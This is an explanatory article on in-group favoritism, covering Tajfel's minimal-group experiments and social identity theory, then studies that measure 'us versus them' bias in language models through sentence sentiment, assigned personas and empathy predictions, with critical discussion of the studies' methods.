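# Social identity biases and in-group favoritism in language models and language-model agents

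## What are in-group favoritism and out-group hostility, and how are they measured?

An in-group is a group that someone belongs to, or thinks they belong to, and an out-group is any other group. In-group favoritism is the tendency to treat or describe members of one's own group better than others because of their membership. Out-group hostility is the tendency to treat or describe another group worse than one would a neutral party. Social psychologists have studied both in people for decades, often with games in which people divide money. More recently, researchers have given versions of the same tests to language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, and some of these models also favor "their" side. Researchers took many of their designs from the human experiments, so some old disputes about what those designs measure also apply to the tests of language models.

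### Tajfel's minimal groups

One influential explanation of group conflict before 1970 was that groups turn on one another when their interests actually conflict. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who set groups of boys against each other at holiday camps, held this view. Henri Tajfel, at the University of Bristol, wanted to find the minimum conditions for discrimination between groups. According to *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact* (Otten, 2016), he planned to start with nearly meaningless groups and add features until discrimination appeared, but it appeared before he had added any. Tajfel described the work in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, a 1970 article for Scientific American, and Tajfel, Billig and colleagues published the research report, *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, in 1971.

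The experimenters asked 14- and 15-year-olds to guess how many dots they saw on a screen or choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They then told each participant privately whether they were in the group of overestimators or underestimators, or in the Klee or Kandinsky group. Participants thought their answers had determined their group, but the experimenters had assigned them at random, as Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas explain in *Minimal Group Effect*. Nobody knew who else was in either group. Each participant then worked through a booklet of payoff matrices. In each matrix, they chose a column that set how much two other people would receive, never themselves. They knew only the code number and group of each recipient. Psychologists now call this a minimal group experiment.

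Brown (2011), in *Prejudice*, reprints one of the 1971 matrices. It has 13 columns. In the first, a Klee member gets 25 points and a Kandinsky member 19. With each step along, the Klee member loses two points and the Kandinsky member loses one, until the last column gives them 1 and 7. Suppose that the person choosing belongs to the Kandinsky group. Three of the columns then correspond to three different aims:

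| Aim of a Kandinsky member | Own group | Other group | Own lead | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain for own group | 19 | 25 | −6 | 44 |
| Fairness | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| Largest difference | 7 | 1 | +6 | 8 |

A Kandinsky member who only wanted their own group to do well would choose the column that gave its member 19, even though the Klee member got more. One who wanted to beat the Klee group would choose the column that gave their own member 7. Kandinsky members' average choice fell between 13/13 and the next column, 12/11.

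Brown notes that the in-group member loses 6 or 7 points through this choice, and he takes it as a case of people maximizing the difference between groups. But an even split already loses six of those points, so fairness could explain most of the sacrifice on this matrix. Fairness cannot explain the small step past the even split, which gives both recipients less and leaves the in-group slightly ahead. The experimenters also showed each matrix with the two groups swapped. A participant who cared only about in-group gain would pick the same column both times, whereas one who wanted the in-group to be ahead would move to the opposite end, so the two answers together are more informative than either alone.

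Other results give better evidence for the competitive motive. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) reports that participants cared more about maximizing their group's lead over the other group than about maximizing their group's gain. They also awarded totals further below the maximum when they divided money between two out-group members than between two in-group members, even though giving out-group members more would have cost the in-group nothing. The favoritism persisted when Billig and Tajfel (1973) told participants that they had been sorted into groups at random.

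Some critics argued that the matrices did not measure the strategies independently, but according to Otten, other researchers built new matrices and got the same basic result. Others suspected that participants favored their group because they took the group names throughout the booklet as a hint that they should. Tajfel and Turner answered that only a tiny minority of participants had any idea of the hypothesis when asked afterwards, and that this minority did not always act on it. That defense is harder to make for a language model, whose training data very probably included descriptions of the experiment.

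The finding has held up, at least in people. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 20 countries by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, which found favoritism in every country, though the amount varied. They also cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Pechar and Kranton, which found that reminders of egalitarian values reduced the bias and appeals to loyalty or competition increased it.

### Self-esteem or expected return

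Tajfel and Turner developed social identity theory to explain these results. The theory assumes that people want to think well of themselves. Part of their self-image, called their social identity, comes from the groups they belong to, and a group's standing depends on how it compares with other groups. People can therefore improve their self-image by putting their group ahead of a relevant rival. In the booklets, money was the only thing on which participants could compare the two groups, which would explain why they gave up some of it to put their own group ahead. The theory applies only if the out-group is worth comparing with and the person has made the group membership part of their self-concept. Being labeled a member by others is not enough. This second condition is a problem for studies of language models, because the only thing an experimenter can do directly is apply the label.

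Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues proposed the main rival account, bounded generalized reciprocity, which holds that people favor the in-group because they expect its members to favor them back. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) describes the dispute as one between preferences (how much people care about each group's welfare) and beliefs (what they expect others to do). Tajfel's design does not quite settle it, because participants could not pay themselves but knew they would receive whatever the other participants allotted to them. A Klee member who expected other Klee members to favor the group therefore had a selfish reason to do the same.

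Yamagishi and Mifune tested this with a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* reports that givers favored their own group when both players knew each other's membership. The favoritism disappeared when only the giver knew the other player's group. If givers had simply preferred their own group, they should still have favored it, because they knew whom the money would help. Yamagishi and Mifune concluded that givers were protecting their reputation among people who expected better treatment from a fellow member.

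In-group favoritism in human cooperation is real but modest. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, pooled experiments in which people decided whether to cooperate with in-group or out-group members. People cooperated more with their in-group, by an average of *d* = 0.32, or about a third of a standard deviation. If choices in both conditions are normally distributed with equal variance, a random choice toward an in-group member is more cooperative than a random choice toward an out-group member about 59% of the time. The difference was 0.42 in games where each player's outcome depended on the other's choice, and 0.19 in games without this mutual dependence, such as the dictator game. It was also larger when both sides knew each other's group. These results fit the reciprocity account well. The 0.19 difference may partly reflect a preference for the in-group,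 but it isn't a clean estimate of that preference because reputation can matter even in a dictator game.

### Preferring one's own and harming others

Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argues that warmth toward one's own group and ill will toward others are separate and have separate causes. The sociologist William Graham Sumner had thought in 1906 that they rise and fall together. In Brewer's earlier study with Donald Campbell of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, almost all the groups rated themselves above the others on traits such as honesty and friendliness. Yet the correlation between how highly a group rated itself and how much distance it kept from outsiders was essentially zero. The sample was small, and keeping one's distance is milder than wanting to do harm, but if Sumner had been right, some correlation should have shown up.

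Brewer also cites laboratory evidence. When participants in minimal groups hand out penalties instead of rewards, she writes, the bias nearly disappears, as if people were willing to help their own group more but reluctant to hurt the other. But Tajfel and colleagues had reported favoritism in the distribution of both rewards and penalties, and according to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, the 2017 meta-analysis found mixed results on this point. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu agree with Brewer, attributing the gap in cooperation to favoritism rather than derogation of the out-group.

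In-group favoritism sometimes leads to out-group hostility, which Brewer attributes to perceived threat, competition for resources or power, and the belief that one's own moral rules apply to everyone. She cites a study in which Black South Africans who identified more strongly with their in-group had more negative attitudes toward Afrikaners, with whom they perceived a conflict, but not toward English-speaking whites. Favoritism can also do harm without hostility. *With malice toward none* (2014) argues that helping members of an advantaged group produces unequal treatment at least as readily as harming members of a disadvantaged one.

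Researchers need a neutral point of comparison to tell in-group favoritism from out-group hostility. Someone who gives 14 points to an in-group member, 10 to a stranger with no group and 10 to an out-group member shows only favoritism. If the amounts are instead 10, 10 and 6, the giver shows only hostility. The gap between in-group and out-group is four points in both cases, so researchers who record only the gap can't tell which they have found.

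Another solution is to give players a separate action for each motive. Everett and colleagues describe a game, devised by Halevy and colleagues, in which players can contribute to either of two pools. Each contribution to either pool gives every in-group member one unit. Contributions to the first pool don't affect the out-group, but each contribution to the second also takes one unit from every out-group member. Since the in-group gains equally either way, a player who chooses the second pool wants the other group to lose, or at least to fall behind.

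Parochial altruism is cooperation within a group combined with hostility toward outsiders. Everett and colleagues use the term more broadly, as another name for in-group favoritism. The narrower meaning is more useful because, on Brewer's evidence, cooperation within a group can easily occur without hostility toward outsiders.

### Models, personas and agents

Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict text, such as the rest of a sentence. Further training to follow instructions, often using human judgments of which answers are better, turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. The difference affects what researchers can ask. Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024), in *I Am Not Them*, found that most models they tried avoided opinion questions by replying that an AI has no personal preferences, so they told the models to answer with a single number.

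A persona is an identity described in a prompt for the model to adopt. Dong and colleagues, who worked with models such as GPT-3.5, used personas that began "You are a person" and then described a strong attachment to individualism or collectivism. A language-model agent is a model that receives a role, a record of past events and a set of possible actions, and then acts over one or more turns. A group label is a visible tag on an agent, such as "Blue team".

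### Three ways to test a model

The simplest test scores the sentiment of completed sentences. A researcher gives the model an opening such as "We are" or "They are", collects many completions, and uses a second program to classify each one as positive, negative or neutral. The test needs no persona or instructions, so it works on base models. It measures the tone the model tends to attach to each pronoun, but it cannot show that the model would treat anybody differently. "They" also may not refer to a rival group, since in ordinary writing it can refer to anyone, including the speaker's children. Another problem is that the test has no neutral baseline. Dong and colleagues, who scored agreement with survey statements instead of sentiment, addressed this by asking the same questions with and without a persona. They could then separately measure how much the persona raised agreement with its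 own values and how much it lowered agreement with opposing ones, although lower agreement with a value does not show that the model would mistreat the people who hold it.

Point-allocation tasks come closer to measuring behavior. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, a preprint by Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), divided 64 agents into two groups and had them choose columns from matrices with two rows and 13 columns, much as Tajfel did. It included choices between two members of the same group as a baseline, and varied how much the out-group lost for each point the in-group gained. Such a test can show whether and how much a group label shifts an agent's choices. But in these matrices one recipient's gain is always the other's loss, so a single choice cannot distinguish a wish to help the in-group from a wish to hurt the out-group.

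Tajfel's matrices are a costless allocation, in which the chooser divides points between two others and has nothing at stake. In a costly allocation, the chooser gives away points they could have kept, which is usually better evidence of how much they care. A language-model agent has nothing to spend points on outside the game, so its willingness to give them up may reflect little more than how the prompt describes the score.

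Researchers can also give an agent a question, show it other agents' answers with their group labels, and record whether it changes its own answer. Adopting an answer after seeing others give it is conformity, and the group effect is how much more the agent conforms to the in-group than to the out-group. This effect makes the agent less accurate when the in-group is wrong. An agent might defer to the in-group because they share a label, because the label suggests competence, or because more in-group members spoke. To isolate the effect of the label, researchers have to keep the answers and the number of speakers fixed and swap only the labels.

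Otten describes a human parallel from an experiment in which preschool children watched one person name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly, and then chose whom to trust about an unfamiliar object. The children normally trusted the person who had been right. This preference disappeared when minimal grouping placed that person in the out-group and the person who had been wrong in the in-group.

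## Do language models write more warmly about "us" than about "them"?

Most language models that researchers have tested write more warmly about "us" than about "them", though many chat models do so only slightly. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) collected sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" from 77 models and compared their tone. The "We are" sentences were more often positive, and the "They are" sentences were more often negative. The models all date from before 2025, ranging from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 and open models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, so the results may not hold for current models.

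### From a two-word prompt to an odds ratio

Hu and colleagues prompted base models with only "We are" or "They are". Each model wrote up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), with enough randomness that its answers differed. This method doesn't work for most chat models. GPT-4 typically replied that the message seemed to have been cut off, and a plain request to finish the sentence produced near-duplicates such as "We are ready to tackle any challenge that comes our way." To get more variety, the researchers first gave these models a random sentence from the web as context, then asked for a sentence starting with "We are" or "They are".

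They discarded sentences with fewer than ten characters or five words, and any that repeated a run of five words from another sentence. They continued until they had 1,000 sentences per pronoun, or 2,000 per model, usually discarding between 40% and 70% of what a model wrote. In an earlier preprint of the paper, which covers 56 models, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) report that for most models given the two-word prompt, the filter kept 30–40% of "We are" sentences and 40–50% of "They are" sentences. If the discarded "We are" sentences were mostly cheerful stock phrases like the one above, the filter made the models look less warm about "us" than their ordinary output would.

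A smaller language model then labeled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. It was a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained to classify the sentiment of tweets. Its labels reflect only tone. For example, it labeled a "We are" sentence negative because the sentence apologized to customers for an inconvenience. Hu and colleagues also tried ten other ways of scoring sentiment, including word lists, and got broadly the same results.

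Finally, they fitted two logistic regressions for each model. The first estimates how the pronoun affects the probability *p* that a sentence is positive:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β₁ × We + β₂ × Variety + β₃ × Length

"We" is 1 for a "We are" sentence and 0 for a "They are" sentence. "Variety" is the number of different words in the sentence divided by the total number. Hu and colleagues included variety and length as rough controls for the quality of the text. The quantity of interest is the odds ratio for the pronoun, e raised to the power β₁, which is 1 if the pronoun makes no difference. The second regression is the same but for negative sentences, with "They are" coded as 1.

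Hu and colleagues call the first odds ratio a measure of ingroup solidarity and the second a measure of outgroup hostility. "Hostility" is too strong a word because the test has no neutral baseline.

### How large the difference is

Fifty-six of the models, most of them base models, could complete the two-word prompts "We are" and "They are." Hu and colleagues pooled these models' sentences and report that "We are" sentences were 93% more likely to be positive and "They are" sentences 115% more likely to be negative. These percentages come from odds ratios of 1.93 and 2.15, so they measure increases in odds rather than probability.

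The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 30% of "They are" sentences are positive, their odds of being positive are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.93 gives odds of about 0.83 for "We are" sentences, which is a probability of 0.83 / 1.83, or about 45%. Someone who applied "93% more likely" to the probability itself would multiply 30% by 1.93 and get 58%.

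The actual shares are close to this example. The following averages for the same 56 models come from counts in the appendix of the preprint by Hu and colleagues:

| Sentence opening | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We are" | 47.6% | 40.6% | 11.8% |
| "They are" | 31.8% | 46.2% | 22.0% |

"We are" sentences were about 50% more likely to be positive than "They are" sentences, and "They are" sentences were nearly twice as likely to be negative as "We are" sentences. These differences are large, but the models also wrote more positive than negative sentences about "them", so the typical "They are" sentence was not hostile.

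Odds ratios can also mislead when one of the outcomes is rare. LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, had one of the highest odds ratios for negative sentences, at 7.9, because only 20 of its "We are" sentences were negative. Of its 1,000 "They are" sentences, 141 were negative, below the average of 220. OPT-IML-30B wrote 383 negative "They are" sentences, but its odds ratio was only 2.6 because it was also often negative about "us". Ranking models by odds ratio would make LLaMA-13B look much more hostile than OPT-IML-30B, even though it wrote far fewer negative sentences about "them".

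Hu and colleagues found the pattern in 52 of 56 models for positive sentences and in 50 for negative ones, using a strict threshold for statistical significance because they were running 112 tests. These results are not fully independent, since 23 of the models are different sizes from just three families (OPT, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT). Larger models did not favor "We are" any more than smaller ones in their positive sentences, and the difference in negative sentences grew only very slightly with size.

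### Human writing and real conversations

The models may have learned the pattern from people. To check whether it exists in human writing, Hu and colleagues took sentences with the same two openings from four large collections of web text that developers commonly use for training, and put them through the same filter, classifier and regressions. They did the same with sentences from two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat (over half a million conversations with ChatGPT) and LMSYS-Chat-1M (a million conversations with 25 models). From these they drew about 20,750 sentences by models and 4,640 by users.

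| Who wrote the sentences | Odds ratio, positive ("We are" against "They are") | Odds ratio, negative ("They are" against "We are") |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models, two-word prompt | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| People, in web text | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Models, in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users, in real conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |

People's writing has the same pattern in all four collections of web text. A commentary in the same journal, *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, gives the natural explanation that models probably absorb the biases in their training text, because developers train them to predict likely words regardless of the text's merits. Hu and colleagues also widened both gaps by training models further on partisan tweets, which supports this explanation.

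Hu and colleagues describe the models' bias as similar to the human average because 44 models did not differ significantly from human text on positive sentences and 42 did not on negative ones. This is weak evidence of similarity. With 1,000 sentences per pronoun and a strict threshold, a model could differ from human text by a fair amount without the difference being significant. When they pooled all the models in their preprint, the bias was somewhat stronger in the models than in the human web text, and the differences were significant. The odds ratios were about 1.9 for models and 1.6 for human text on positive sentences, and about 2.1 and 1.7 on negative ones.

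In the conversations, users and models were about equally positive about "us", but users were much more negative about "them". If 12% of "We are" sentences were negative, then based on the odds ratios in the table, about 18% of the models' "They are" sentences and 26% of the users' would be negative. Users had a higher odds ratio for negative sentences than models in both collections.

The figures for models in conversation are hard to interpret because the models were answering requests. If a user asks for a story about invaders, the model will write something unpleasant about them. If a user asks about vitamins, a sentence starting "They are" will probably refer to vitamins. The figures also don't match the controlled test very well. GPT-4 had odds ratios of 1.04 and 1.00 when given a random sentence as context, indicating no bias, whereas the ChatGPT models in WildChat, which included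 GPT-4, had odds ratios of 1.71 and 1.40. Hu and colleagues suggest that users' own bias may affect the replies, or that the training that makes chat models behave well has less effect in long conversations. Differences in subject matter could also explain the gap.

### The test in Chinese

Liu, Li and colleagues adapted the test to Mandarin in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026), which they first released in October 2025 and later revised for publication. They tested ten models from Chinese developers, of which five were base models, including Qwen3-8B-Base and Baichuan2-7B-Base, and five were instruction-tuned, including DeepSeek-V3 and ERNIE-4.5-Turbo. Their sample is more recent than that of Hu and colleagues, though some of the models are now old too.

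Written Mandarin has two words for "they" when it refers to people, and they sound identical. 他们 is the default, for mixed groups or groups of unspecified gender, and 她们 refers only to women. Liu and colleagues used eight openings for each pronoun, such as "We are", "We often" and "We believe". When a model refused to complete an opening on its own, they put a neutral sentence from the web before it, using the same set of sentences for every pronoun.

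Three programs labeled the sentiment of each response, and the majority label decided. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, broke ties and was also among the ten models being tested. Three of the researchers labeled 200 sentences by hand and agreed with the automatic labels 83.5% of the time. That is good enough to detect a consistent direction, but labeling errors matter more when the effects are small.

Many of the effects were small. The odds ratios were above 1 for nearly all the models, but many fell between 1.0 and 1.2. An odds ratio of 1.2 would raise a 30% share of positive sentences to only 34%. The base models had larger gaps, which came more from negative sentences about "them" than from positive sentences about "us". Qwen3-8B-Base was no more positive about "us" than about "them".

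Liu and colleagues then tested 240 social groups in 13 categories, including age, nationality, region, religion and disease. They used openings such as "As Shanghainese, we are" and "As Shanghainese, they are". They report results for one model, Qwen3-8B-Base, in which the pattern extended across a wide range of groups. In the October 2025 version, they identified gender, education and nationality as the categories with the strongest bias. They chose Qwen3-8B-Base as representative of base models, but it had not favored "us" in the general test, so it is an odd choice for showing how widely the pattern extends.

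Liu and colleagues also checked 4,079 Chinese sentences from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. With 他们 as the out-group, the odds ratios were about 1.6 for positive sentences and 1.4 for negative ones. Only 65 sentences used 她们, too few for a useful comparison. In the revised version of their paper, they call this evidence exploratory and advise caution, though in the October 2025 version they had concluded that real conversations amplify the bias. The caution is justified because 85% of the sentences came from conversations with versions of GPT-3.5, and comparing those with the output of ten Chinese models can't show how conversation affects the bias in any of these models.

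### Does "they" refer to an out-group?

The gap may only show that "they" appears in more negative text, since the word need not refer to a rival group. Companies and clubs naturally use "we are" in introductions, which are nearly always flattering, while "they are" is more common in reports and complaints about other people. A model that had learned only these writing habits would produce the results above.

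People's use of pronouns in real rivalries partly supports the objection. *Do they mean 'us'?* (2024) labels each reference in sports fans' comments as in-group, out-group or neither. Fans refer to teams by name, by pronoun or only by implication, so the labeling takes into account which team the writer supports and what is happening in the game. This context matters because a fan who writes "they threw it away" could easily mean their own team, and an isolated "They are" lacks it.

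In the preprint, Hu and colleagues tried to rule out differences in subject matter as an explanation. They used a statistical model to sort the sentences from 51 models into 60 topics and found that "We are" and "They are" sentences tended to be about different things. After they added topic to the regressions, 44 of the models still showed a significant gap in positive sentences, and 37 showed one in negative sentences. For some models, the gap in negative sentences shrank considerably. LLaMA-13B's odds ratio for negative sentences fell from 7.9 to 5.2, and Llama 2-7B's fell from 3.9 to 2.4, while their odds ratios for positive sentences hardly changed. So subject matter explains part of the negativity toward "them" but much less of the warmth toward "us".

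This control may correct for too little or too much. Sixty topics describe short sentences only crudely, so some differences in subject probably remain. But the model generates the topic after the pronoun. If it tends to write about crime after "They are", that tendency may be part of the bias, and controlling for topic removes it.

A better control is to name the group. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-2 openings such as "As women, we are" and "As women, they are", and did the same with men, US Republicans, US Democrats and Cambridge students. The odds ratios were similar to those for the bare pronouns. Both openings are about women and differ in whether the speaker is one of them, so the difference in warmth can't come from "they" referring to a less likable set of people. This is the best evidence that the effect is related to group membership, but Hu and colleagues ran the test only on the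 smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and is tiny by later standards. Liu and colleagues extended the same design to a larger model, using 240 groups.

But even this comparison doesn't isolate group membership, because people also speak well of themselves as individuals. It would be easy to test whether models also write more warmly after "I am" than after "She is". If they do, and by about the same amount, the difference between "we" and "they" might be ordinary self-presentation.

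Other variations on the prompt are less informative about this objection. Hu and colleagues got similar results with openings such as "Ours is" and "Theirs is", or "We believe" and "They believe", but these keep the contrast between first and third person. They also placed the request inside a conversation between a person and an AI assistant, which a second person joined to ask for help finishing a sentence. All the base models tested this way were still significantly more negative about "them", and some became less positive about "us". Hu and colleagues suspected that hostile remarks about other groups in the sample conversations had affected the results. The size of the gap therefore depends on the surrounding text.

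Chinese has two words for "they", a default form and a feminine form, and both exclude the speaker. Liu and colleagues found that some base models were more negative after the feminine form than after the default, while instruction-tuned models were about equally negative after both. The difference in the base models shows that the choice of pronoun matters separately from whether the speaker belongs to the group.

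For a base model, the objection and the usual interpretation may amount to much the same thing. The model has learned which words tend to follow "They are", and if people write unkindly about outsiders, it will have learned that too. Inferring the model's own loyalties from this is more doubtful. A base model continues the text of whichever speaker the opening suggests, and the in-group belongs to that speaker. The "we" may be a group of talented young people in one completion and a company apologizing to its customers in the next. The title *Large language models act as if they are part of a group* goes further than these experiments can support.

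### What sentiment misses

A negative sentence is not always hostile. "They are hungry and have nowhere to sleep" expresses sympathy, but a sentiment classifier would probably still count it toward hostility. If models often describe "them" as victims, the negative odds ratio overstates how hostile their text is. A study could test this by having people sort a sample of the negative sentences into blame, insult and sympathy.

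Liu and colleagues point out that a sentence can also be positive and still do harm, as when it praises women for being naturally submissive. They therefore added a second measure, toxicity, using Perspective API, which scores each sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to drive someone out of a discussion. Instruction-tuned models often had small gaps in sentiment, but their gaps in toxicity were more persistent. Several models also had higher toxicity scores after the feminine 她们 than after the default 他们, sometimes when sentiment differed little. The toxicity score can still miss polite stereotypes, which are neither rude nor likely to make anyone leave.

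People tend to describe an out-group's bad behavior in more abstract terms than their own group's, a habit psychologists have documented but neither measure detects. Someone might say that a friend "pushed a man" but that a rival "is aggressive". Both descriptions are negative, but the second presents one act as a trait. Openings such as "They are" are poorly suited to studying this habit in models because they already favor descriptions of traits over actions.

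Toxicity scores also have the same basic limit as sentiment scores, because they measure a model's tone toward groups and not how it treats them. GPT-4 showed no gap in the sentence test, but it might still divide money unfairly between two groups.

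## What changes when a model is given a social identity?

When a prompt begins with "You are a Republican", a model tends to agree more with Republican views and less with Democratic ones. Models given political personas also write more partisan sentences about "us" and "them". These changes are often large, but they may reflect the model's own biases less than what it has learned about how Republicans and Democrats talk.

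### Agreement with each side's values

The claim that an assigned identity turns a model against the other side more than it draws the model toward its own comes from two 2024 papers by Wenchao Dong and colleagues. In the first, *I Am Not Them*, they had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 rate their agreement with eight individualist and nine collectivist statements from 1 to 9. They gave the models an individualist persona in English, French and German, and a collectivist one in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On average, the persona raised GPT-3.5's agreement with its own side's values by 1.15 points and lowered its agreement with the other side's by 3.96 points, or 3.45 times as much. The ratio was 5.18 for Gemini and 1.84 for Llama 2.

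The scale may explain much of this asymmetry. Without a persona, GPT-3.5 already agreed with both sets of values, so its ratings had little room to rise and a lot of room to fall. In English, its agreement with individualism started at 7.00 and rose by 1.49 of a possible 2 points (about 75%), while its agreement with collectivism fell by 3.96 of a possible 6.37 points (62%). Averaged over the six languages, the rise was 71% of the maximum and the fall was 61%, so by this measure the in-group effect was slightly larger.

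The persona's wording probably contributed too. It described someone who attaches "extremely more importance" to one set of values. A model that already agrees with both sets can follow that instruction mainly by rejecting the other.

The second paper, *Persona Setting Pitfall* (Dong, Chin and colleagues, 2024), used political identities. It gave GPT-4o six statements associated with each US party, and the model answered each one 100 times on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The table's last column divides each change by the distance from the starting point to the end of the scale.

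| Identity | Statements | No identity | With identity | Change | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | Republican | −1.53 | 0.90 | +2.43 | 54% |
| Republican | Democratic | 2.43 | −0.54 | −2.97 | 55% |
| Democrat | Democratic | 2.43 | 2.84 | +0.41 | 72% |
| Democrat | Republican | −1.53 | −2.54 | −1.02 | 69% |

The out-group effect is larger in points for both identities, but the shares are almost equal. In the abstract, the researchers claim only that out-group bias is as strong as in-group favoritism. Which effect is larger depends on the format. When the researchers also asked for reasons, the Republican identity raised GPT-4o's agreement with Republican statements by 2.44 points and lowered its agreement with Democratic ones by only 1.86.

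The limits of the scale cannot explain everything, though. When given the Republican identity, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama 2 had about equal room to move in both directions, but they moved away from Democratic statements by 2.26 to 3.08 points and toward Republican ones by only 0.75 to 1.71. Safety training may have made them less likely to endorse some of the Republican statements. Gemini consistently refused to respond to "No one can feel naturally homosexual", so the researchers left that statement out of its results.

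Dong and colleagues also told GPT-4o to suppose it was a man or a woman and showed it hostile statements about each sex, such as "Women are too easily offended." These statements are closer to judgments of people than the political statements are. As a man, GPT-4o rejected hostile statements about men more strongly, by 0.74 points, and those about women less strongly, by 0.50. As a woman, it rejected both less strongly, by 0.52 points for statements about men and 0.15 for statements about women. The male identity therefore had a larger in-group effect than out-group effect, while the female identity produced no in-group favoritism. On average, GPT-4o still disagreed with both sets of statements in every condition.

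Some of the political shift comes from the model following instructions. The Republican prompt also told GPT-4o that it believed in fewer government services and a free market. Using only the party label or only the description of beliefs produced much smaller effects in the same direction. But neither prompt mentioned abortion or homosexuality, so on those topics the model had to rely on what it had learned about each party. Dong and colleagues also propose using the Republican identity to offset GPT-4o's liberal lean.

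### Sentences written as a liberal or a conservative

*Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) added political personas to the "We are" and "They are" test. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-3.1, Gemma 2, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 each wrote one set of sentences without a political persona, one as a "Conservative" and one as a "Liberal" in US politics. GPT-4.1 then scored every sentence from 0 (no us-versus-them bias) to 100 (strong favoritism or hostility). Prama and colleagues call the average score "in-group solidarity" for the "We are" sentences and "out-group hostility" for the "They are" sentences.

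The conservative persona scored higher on hostility than the liberal one, by 18.6 points in GPT-4.1 (87.2 against 68.6), 8.9 in Grok, 7.1 in DeepSeek and 3.3 in Llama. The liberal persona scored higher on solidarity by 15.9 points in Llama and 4.1 in Gemma, while the two personas had similar solidarity scores in DeepSeek and Grok.

Prama and colleagues also fitted regressions to the sentences from all the models:

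| Persona | Solidarity coefficient | Hostility coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Conservative | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Liberal | 0.92 | 0.53 |

Both personas increased both kinds of bias. For solidarity, the two personas differed less from each other than either did from having no persona.

The contrast between conservatives and liberals therefore depends on two personas, each described in a single line, and other results in the paper don't fully support it. OLMoE, an open model that Prama and colleagues tested separately, had a solidarity score of 41.5 as a conservative and 20.0 as a liberal, the opposite of the main finding. Of the three models they scored before training them to be less biased, LLaMA-7B and Gemma 2 also had higher solidarity scores as conservatives, and GPT-2's scores were almost equal. These results support the hostility finding better. OLMoE, LLaMA-7B and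 Gemma 2 all had higher hostility scores as conservatives, though the difference in LLaMA-7B was only 0.4 points, and GPT-2 had a slightly higher score as a liberal.

The scores are also hard to interpret. One sentence written as a liberal, "We are advocates for evidence-based policymaking and scientific progress," received the maximum score of 100, so a high score doesn't always mean a sentence is extreme. On a sample of 500 sentences, GPT-4.1's scores differed from human ratings by an average of 12.6 points. Random errors of this size would mostly cancel out over thousands of sentences, but a tendency to score one party's language more harshly would not.

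Prama and colleagues also scored the sentences without relying on GPT-4.1's judgment, by averaging the happiness ratings of the words in them, using a dictionary that rates words from 1 to 9. The average was 0.25 points lower for the conservative persona than for the liberal one, compared with a difference of 0.47 between "They are" and "We are" sentences. Like other sentiment scores, this average doesn't distinguish blame from sympathy.

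The two conditions are also hard to compare because "they" often refers to different people in each. Some of the conservative persona's most typical sentences accuse "them" of promoting socialism, while some of the liberal persona's use "They are" to praise advocates of social justice, who are presumably on the liberal's own side. This alone would make the liberal persona look less hostile. When Prama and colleagues told the models to write about the opposing side, hostility rose by an average of 9.1% for the liberal persona and 7.7% for the conservative one. The conservative persona still had higher scores, so the pronoun doesn't explain the whole difference.

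The comparison with no persona has a similar weakness, because the persona prompts mention US politics and so change the subject as well as the speaker's identity. Without a persona, a typical sentence might be about people growing tomatoes in their backyard. It would help to compare the persona sentences with political sentences from a model that has no assigned side.

### Judging how strongly other people feel

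In another kind of test, the model has one identity and judges a person who has another. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) used 6,050 short accounts people had written about emotional events in their lives, such as feeling sad after dozens of job rejections. The model had to predict the strength of the emotion from 0 to 100. Its persona might be "a white person", while the person in the story was Black. The researchers tested every pairing of 18 terms for four racial or ethnic groups, every pairing of 21 nationalities, and every pairing of five religions.

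The four models, all from 2024, predicted stronger emotions on average when the persona and the person in the story belonged to the same group. The average gap was 2.11 standard deviations for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 1.20 for Qwen 2, 0.77 for Mistral and 0.13 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. For religion, the larger Llama's gap was often slightly negative.

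These numbers aren't comparable to the average difference of 0.32 in studies of human cooperation. Hou and colleagues first averaged thousands of predictions for each pair of identities, then measured the gap against the spread of those averages. Averaging removes the variation between stories, so a modest difference can look enormous. For the smaller Llama they also report the spread, which makes it possible to convert its gaps to points:

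| Pairs differ in | Gap with original stories | Gap with third-person stories |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 27 points | 13 points |
| Nationality | 29 points | 17 points |
| Religion | 37 points | 22 points |

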